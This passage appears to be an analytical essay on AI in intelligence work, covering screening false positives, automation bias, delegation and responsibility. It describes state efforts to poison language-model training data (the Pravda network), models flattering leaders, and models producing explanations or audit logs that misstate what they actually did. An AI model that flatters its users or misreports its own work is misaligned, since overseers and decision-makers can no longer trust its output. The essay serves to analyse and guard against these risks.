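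An agency that gathers public information with AI is especially vulnerable to being misled by repeated claims. If a program collects a million posts and ranks claims by how many accounts repeat them, whoever controls the most accounts can push claims up the ranking. False material can also reach analysts later, through the language models they consult. Collectors should therefore record where each item first appeared and count copies as one source. GIJN recommends that investigators show their working and the origin of their data so that others can repeat the analysis. An agency can't always share these details publicly, but it can share them with a second internal team. For the few claims that matter most, it should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a new satellite image or an agent's report.

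### Secrecy and British law

In November 2026, Privacy International argued that British agencies use AI to gather and analyse huge amounts of public and private data almost entirely in secret and with few guardrails. Better methods of collection do not answer that objection. The group also cites American reports of "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted US scheme that reviewed student visa holders' social media accounts. That was immigration policing, but it shows how a public post can have serious consequences when AI is used to review everyone's posts.

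Privacy International finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on surveillance by British agencies. It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. Its account of what the agencies do is less certain because, given their secrecy, it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries.

The articles by Gioe and Manganello and by Colley and Dylan came out a year before the report, so neither discusses it. The government bases its case on existing controls, which require a minister to sign the most intrusive warrants and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, to approve them. The former heads of the CIA and MI6 also gave a more reassuring picture in 2024, describing how they used AI to summarise material, find key information and test the security of their own operations.

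These controls are weakest for public information. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of such data, an agency can add more datasets to it without asking again. This makes sense for a telephone directory, but less sense for data that AI can combine, because the privacy test is applied to each dataset separately and much of the intrusion comes from joining them. AI can use a running route, a charity donation and the background of a photograph to work out someone's religion or whom they are secretly meeting.

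## Processing, analysis and the place of human judgment

By this point in the invented border crisis, the agencies have thousands of intercepted calls, videos, satellite pictures and agents' reports, and the foreign minister wants two pages by Friday. AI can help at every step of turning that material into the two pages. Dylan and his co-authors want analysts to use it as a co-pilot. Gioe comes closest to discussing analysis in the joint paper on Putin, which is not about AI.

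### From raw reports to an assessment

According to The Cipher Brief, an NSA programme automatically identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of millions of intercepted messages. But an accurate translation can still mislead. If a brigade officer says that "the guests arrive on Thursday", software will translate the words correctly, while a linguist who has listened to this brigade for three years may know that "guests" means inspectors from the capital. A model with three years of transcripts might work this out too, so linguists are most useful on the few calls that could change the assessment.

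Sorting is riskier, because nobody reads the reports that a filter leaves out. Filters also flag too much. Privacy International thinks agencies can probably use AI to identify intelligence targets, but false positives make this difficult. In an invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real targets. It detects 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags about 10,000 people, of whom about 10 are real targets, so a flagged person has only about a one in a thousand chance of being one.

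Catching the last 1 per cent of targets would hardly change this. For half the flagged people to be real targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to 0.001 per cent. A second, equally accurate filter would cut the list to about 110 people if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they often won't be. If both filters react to late-night calls abroad, for example, a nurse with family overseas will set off both. Checking the original list at an hour a person would take one analyst about six years, so an agency will be tempted to act on the flag alone.

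Summaries can lose the reasons for doubting a report. Suppose an agent says that his brother-in-law, a driver at the defence ministry, heard that the president had decided to attack. A model might shorten this to "a source reports that the president has decided to attack". Nothing in that summary is made up, but the analyst can no longer tell that the story is third-hand. If an allied service has passed on the same driver's story, the next summary may refer to two sources. Models can also add false details, because they generate plausible text, which can be wrong. Newer models make fewer such errors than the chatbot that Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld tried. Linking each sentence to the original report helps, provided someone opens the links for the important claims.

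AI is good at producing hypotheses. The analysts had three explanations for the tanks, and a model might add one that nobody had considered, such as a president who wants his least loyal generals far from the capital. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Analysts may give these too much weight because they sound authoritative, and then pass on an illusion of understanding when they share their work. Readers tend to treat a well-organised argument as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A model can write an equally well-organised case for the exercise, the bluff and the invasion, so good organisation is no longer evidence for any of them. Analysts do better to ask what each explanation predicts that the others don't, as they did with the blood supplies.

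A model can also estimate how likely an invasion is, but its figure doesn't show how much confidence the evidence deserves. A 70 per cent estimate based on three independent agents is more reliable than the same estimate based on one driver's gossip. At a University of Virginia conference described in NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), the researcher Rebecca Hersman warned that models tend to give an answer even when they lack the information for one. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame worried about their bias towards recent material. In the border case, forty new videos of tanks could crowd out a five-year-old report on how the president behaved in the last crisis, although the old report is better evidence of what he intends. Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official, was more hopeful and thought AI would help with confidence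 levels if experts integrated it properly.

Deception, Dylan's main subject as a historian, is a better reason to keep people involved. A model may be better than any analyst at noticing that two reports among thousands contradict each other. But if an agency relies on a commercial model, an adversary may be able to buy access to it and test versions of a deception until one works. It is much harder to run such tests on a particular team of analysts. Analysts provide this protection only if they form their own view, which they may stop doing once the model is usually right.

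The CIA's "autonomous" report has been described as AI-assisted, but Semafor reported in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) that nobody was involved in writing it. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years.

### Automation bias and the training of analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, which is about military AI, argues that these systems are attractive because they reduce mental effort, and that this also leads people to hand over their judgment.

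A more accurate model can lead to more errors in the finished assessment if analysts check its work less carefully. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 summaries, and a wary analyst catches nine in ten of those mistakes. One summary in 200 then reaches the assessment with a mistake. A newer model makes a mistake in only 1 of every 100, but the analyst relaxes and catches just one in five, so one summary in 125 gets through with a mistake. If the newer model's error rate fell to one in 1,000, fewer mistakes would get through than with the older model, even if nobody checked. The risk is probably greatest when a tool is accurate enough that people trust it but still makes enough mistakes to need careful checking.

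The screening filter creates the opposite habit, because its reviewers clear 999 innocent people for every target and learn that "no" is nearly always the right answer. An agency can measure both habits by planting known cases. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice. An agency could put false sentences into a few summaries each week and count how many its analysts catch.

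Junior analysts have traditionally learned about a country through dull work such as sorting cables and summarising speeches. If a model does this work, the agency saves money now but will have fewer people in ten years who can tell when the model is wrong. Baxter, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, wants agencies to keep a strong analytic workforce and use AI to supplement its judgment. New analysts could write their own short assessments before seeing the model's, which would also let the agency compare the two.

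### Leaders who prefer their own answers

Dylan and Gioe have written together about only one analytic risk, the pressure to tell leaders what they want to hear. They discuss it in *The autocrat's intelligence paradox* (2023), a paper on Putin written with Grossfeld. Once an official has lost access to the ruler for bringing unwelcome news, his colleagues soften their own reports. The ruler then sees everyone agree with him and becomes more confident in his view. The KCSI website's summary of Dylan and Grossfeld's June 2026 article accuses the Trump administration of shooting the messenger.

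Although an AI model has no career to protect, it can learn to agree with users because developers train it partly on what users like. An official can also rephrase a question until the answer suits him. An analyst under the same pressure could object, resign or complain to an inspector. Hersman told the Virginia panel that policymakers frustrated by secret sources and methods may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers. A president who did this could get a fluent case for his policy in seconds, with no analyst present to mention the contrary evidence.

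### Russia and what models say about the past

Dylan and Grossfeld's "Revisionist Future" (2025) links Russia's assault on language models to "the politics of eternity", the historian Timothy Snyder's phrase for politics built on an endless story of national innocence and returning enemies. A government that practises this politics needs to control the past to justify what it does now. In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and seven months later he launched the full-scale invasion.

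Language models are an attractive target because many people now ask them about history. Models learn from text on the web, and many also search it before answering, so a state that publishes enough text can hope to influence both what they learn and what they find. The American research group DFRLab reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda and almost certainly aims to shape models' answers. DFRLab found the network's material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, and saw signs that models had absorbed some of it.

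It is less clear whether this changes many of chatbots' answers. In a sceptical commentary, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked whether the alarm had become a moral panic. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning. They blamed gaps in coverage that leave chatbots with few better sources to cite. The study was small, and there is stronger evidence that Russia intends to influence chatbots than that it has succeeded.

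The gaps should concern intelligence analysts, who often ask about places and groups that few good sources cover. A question about the 1991 settlement in a minor border district is much more likely to fall into a gap than one about the Second World War. Analysts also use history to judge intentions. If a model generates a false claim that the district's people have always wanted to join the larger state, an analyst may expect an invasion to meet little resistance. The assessment could then be wrong even if every secret report were accurate.

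Models can distort history even without Russian involvement. In the tests reported in *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026), every model became sharply more revisionist when the user asked for a revisionist account. An analyst may have a good reason to ask for one, since she needs to know how the larger state's leaders see the past, but she should label the answer as their version before a colleague copies it into a background paper. Makhortykh and colleagues showed in *Stochastic lies* (HKS Misinformation Review) that chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. It is therefore sensible to ask an important question several times, in more than one language, and to check the answer with a historian or against an archive.

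### How good human judgment is

The case for keeping people in charge is weaker if their judgment is poor. In *Meat Versus Machines*, Gerras and Hill argue that it is dangerous to assume human intuition is superior. Both teach at the US Army War College and write about military decisions, but their evidence also applies to intelligence analysts. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical methods made predictions as well as or better than experts did. Experts also often reach different conclusions when they look at the same data twice.

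Gary Klein, another psychologist, found that experienced firefighters make fast and effective decisions by matching a fire to ones they remember. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by arguing that experts can trust their intuition only if their environment is regular, they have practised in it many times and they learn quickly whether they were right. An analyst who predicts invasions meets almost none of these conditions. She may see three such crises in a career. If her warning leads the minister to act and the larger state backs down, her correct forecast will look like a false alarm.

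This is a serious objection to human judgment about intentions, but it doesn't show that machines are better at it. Meehl's statistical methods worked on problems with many past cases and known outcomes, and nobody has a thousand earlier decisions by this president to fit a formula to. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* argued similarly in 2024 that intelligence consists of uncertain and contradictory fragments that suit AI poorly. Models have since become much better at reasoning from fragments, though like people they lack feedback on rare events.

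Experiments on people working with AI give a mixed picture. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a model told to forecast carefully, and others could consult one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both forecasting assistants made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the careful assistant's advantage rose to 41 per cent, while the overconfident one's was 29 per cent. It is a little worrying that deliberately poor advice helped so much, because users would have struggled to notice that it was poor.

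That experiment did not test the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. People added mistakes because they couldn't tell when to overrule the AI. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who were good at the task were also better at judging when to trust the AI.

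These experiments used older models and did not test intelligence analysts working with secret files. Still, the bird result supports the co-pilot idea only while the analyst is the better forecaster. If models overtake analysts at forecasting, an analyst who adjusts every estimate by instinct may make the estimates less accurate. Agencies can check whether analysts or models are better by asking both for hundreds of small forecasts, such as whether a given brigade will leave its barracks by Friday, and recording how often each is right.

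### Delegation and responsibility

A different argument for human judgment does not depend on who forecasts better. In *AI and Expertise* (September 2026), a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin described intelligence as something that decision-makers delegate. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect its missiles, so they delegate the work of observing and "sense-making" to an intelligence service. The service collects information and works out what it means, to reduce their uncertainty and give them an advantage over rivals.

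Ministers delegate assessment to analysts, and an analyst who uses a model delegates part of that work again. She still answers to the minister for the assessment, just as a builder who hires an electrician answers to the homeowner for the wiring. She can't do this if she doesn't know which parts the model did. The minister also needs a person to question, one who loses standing after being careless. An agency can switch off a bad model, but that doesn't hold anyone responsible for relying on it.

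Several reasons for keeping people in charge will weaken as models improve. The need for human knowledge of context is the most likely to weaken, because context depends largely on how many documents a model can use. Models may also become better than analysts at inferring a leader's intentions, although a lack of evidence will limit models and analysts alike. The effect on deception is harder to predict, since deceivers will have better models too. Decision-makers' trust in models could rise or fall. A minister who has watched a system make good forecasts for five years may reasonably trust it over a new analyst.

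Responsibility doesn't weaken in the same way, because it depends on who has the authority to decide and who must answer for the result. The same is true of choices about values, since even a perfect forecast could not settle how many civilian deaths a government should risk to stop an invasion. McCool told the Virginia panel that AI can't make such judgments and should have no part in targeting decisions. The second claim goes further than the first, because AI could help officers check whether a building is a school without deciding whether to strike it.

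### Advice on analysis and the published standards

On analysis, Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld mainly recommend the co-pilot role and the training it requires. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) defines the training more narrowly and argues that analysts need enough AI literacy to judge what a tool produces, but not the skills to build one. This seems right for most analysts. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), by the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, takes a similar position and asks designers to fit the technology to people's work.

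The published standards deal more with the finished assessment. ICD 203, the American directive on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. It also defines terms of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, compared with about 55 to 75 per cent on the British yardstick. These rules still work when a model has drafted the text, but they don't cover the model's own estimates. Such an estimate is not evidence, because it adds no observation, and it isn't the analyst's judgment either. McAuliffe warned that AI can't yet explain its reasoning well enough to support confidence in it. A model can write out its reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer.

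CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned, comes closer to filling the gap. It recommends guidance on communicating uncertainty in assessments that draw on AI, formal accreditation for the systems, and a layered approach in which the minister gets a plain judgment and can ask for technical detail. The layered approach goes well with the co-pilot idea, which otherwise gives the minister no way of knowing how much of the work the analyst did. But accreditation would have to keep up with new models. Bruce Frost of Rhombus Power, a company that sells AI to governments, told the Virginia panel that it is usually better to build a model for intelligence from scratch than to adapt a commercial one. An agency that built its own would probably fall behind the commercial models quickly.

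The label "AI-assisted" is too vague to be useful, because it covers both a translated call and a forecast of war. A better note would list which steps the model performed, which originals a person read, and whether the main judgment depends on anything nobody checked. In The Cipher Brief's account of analysis after the intelligence cycle, the alternatives that analysts considered and the biases they weighed are rarely included with a finished report, and AI could keep them in a log that others can audit. A reviewer could use such a log to find the driver behind the "two sources" before the minister relied on them. The log would have to record what the system and the analyst actually did, since a model could easily write a convincing history afterwards.
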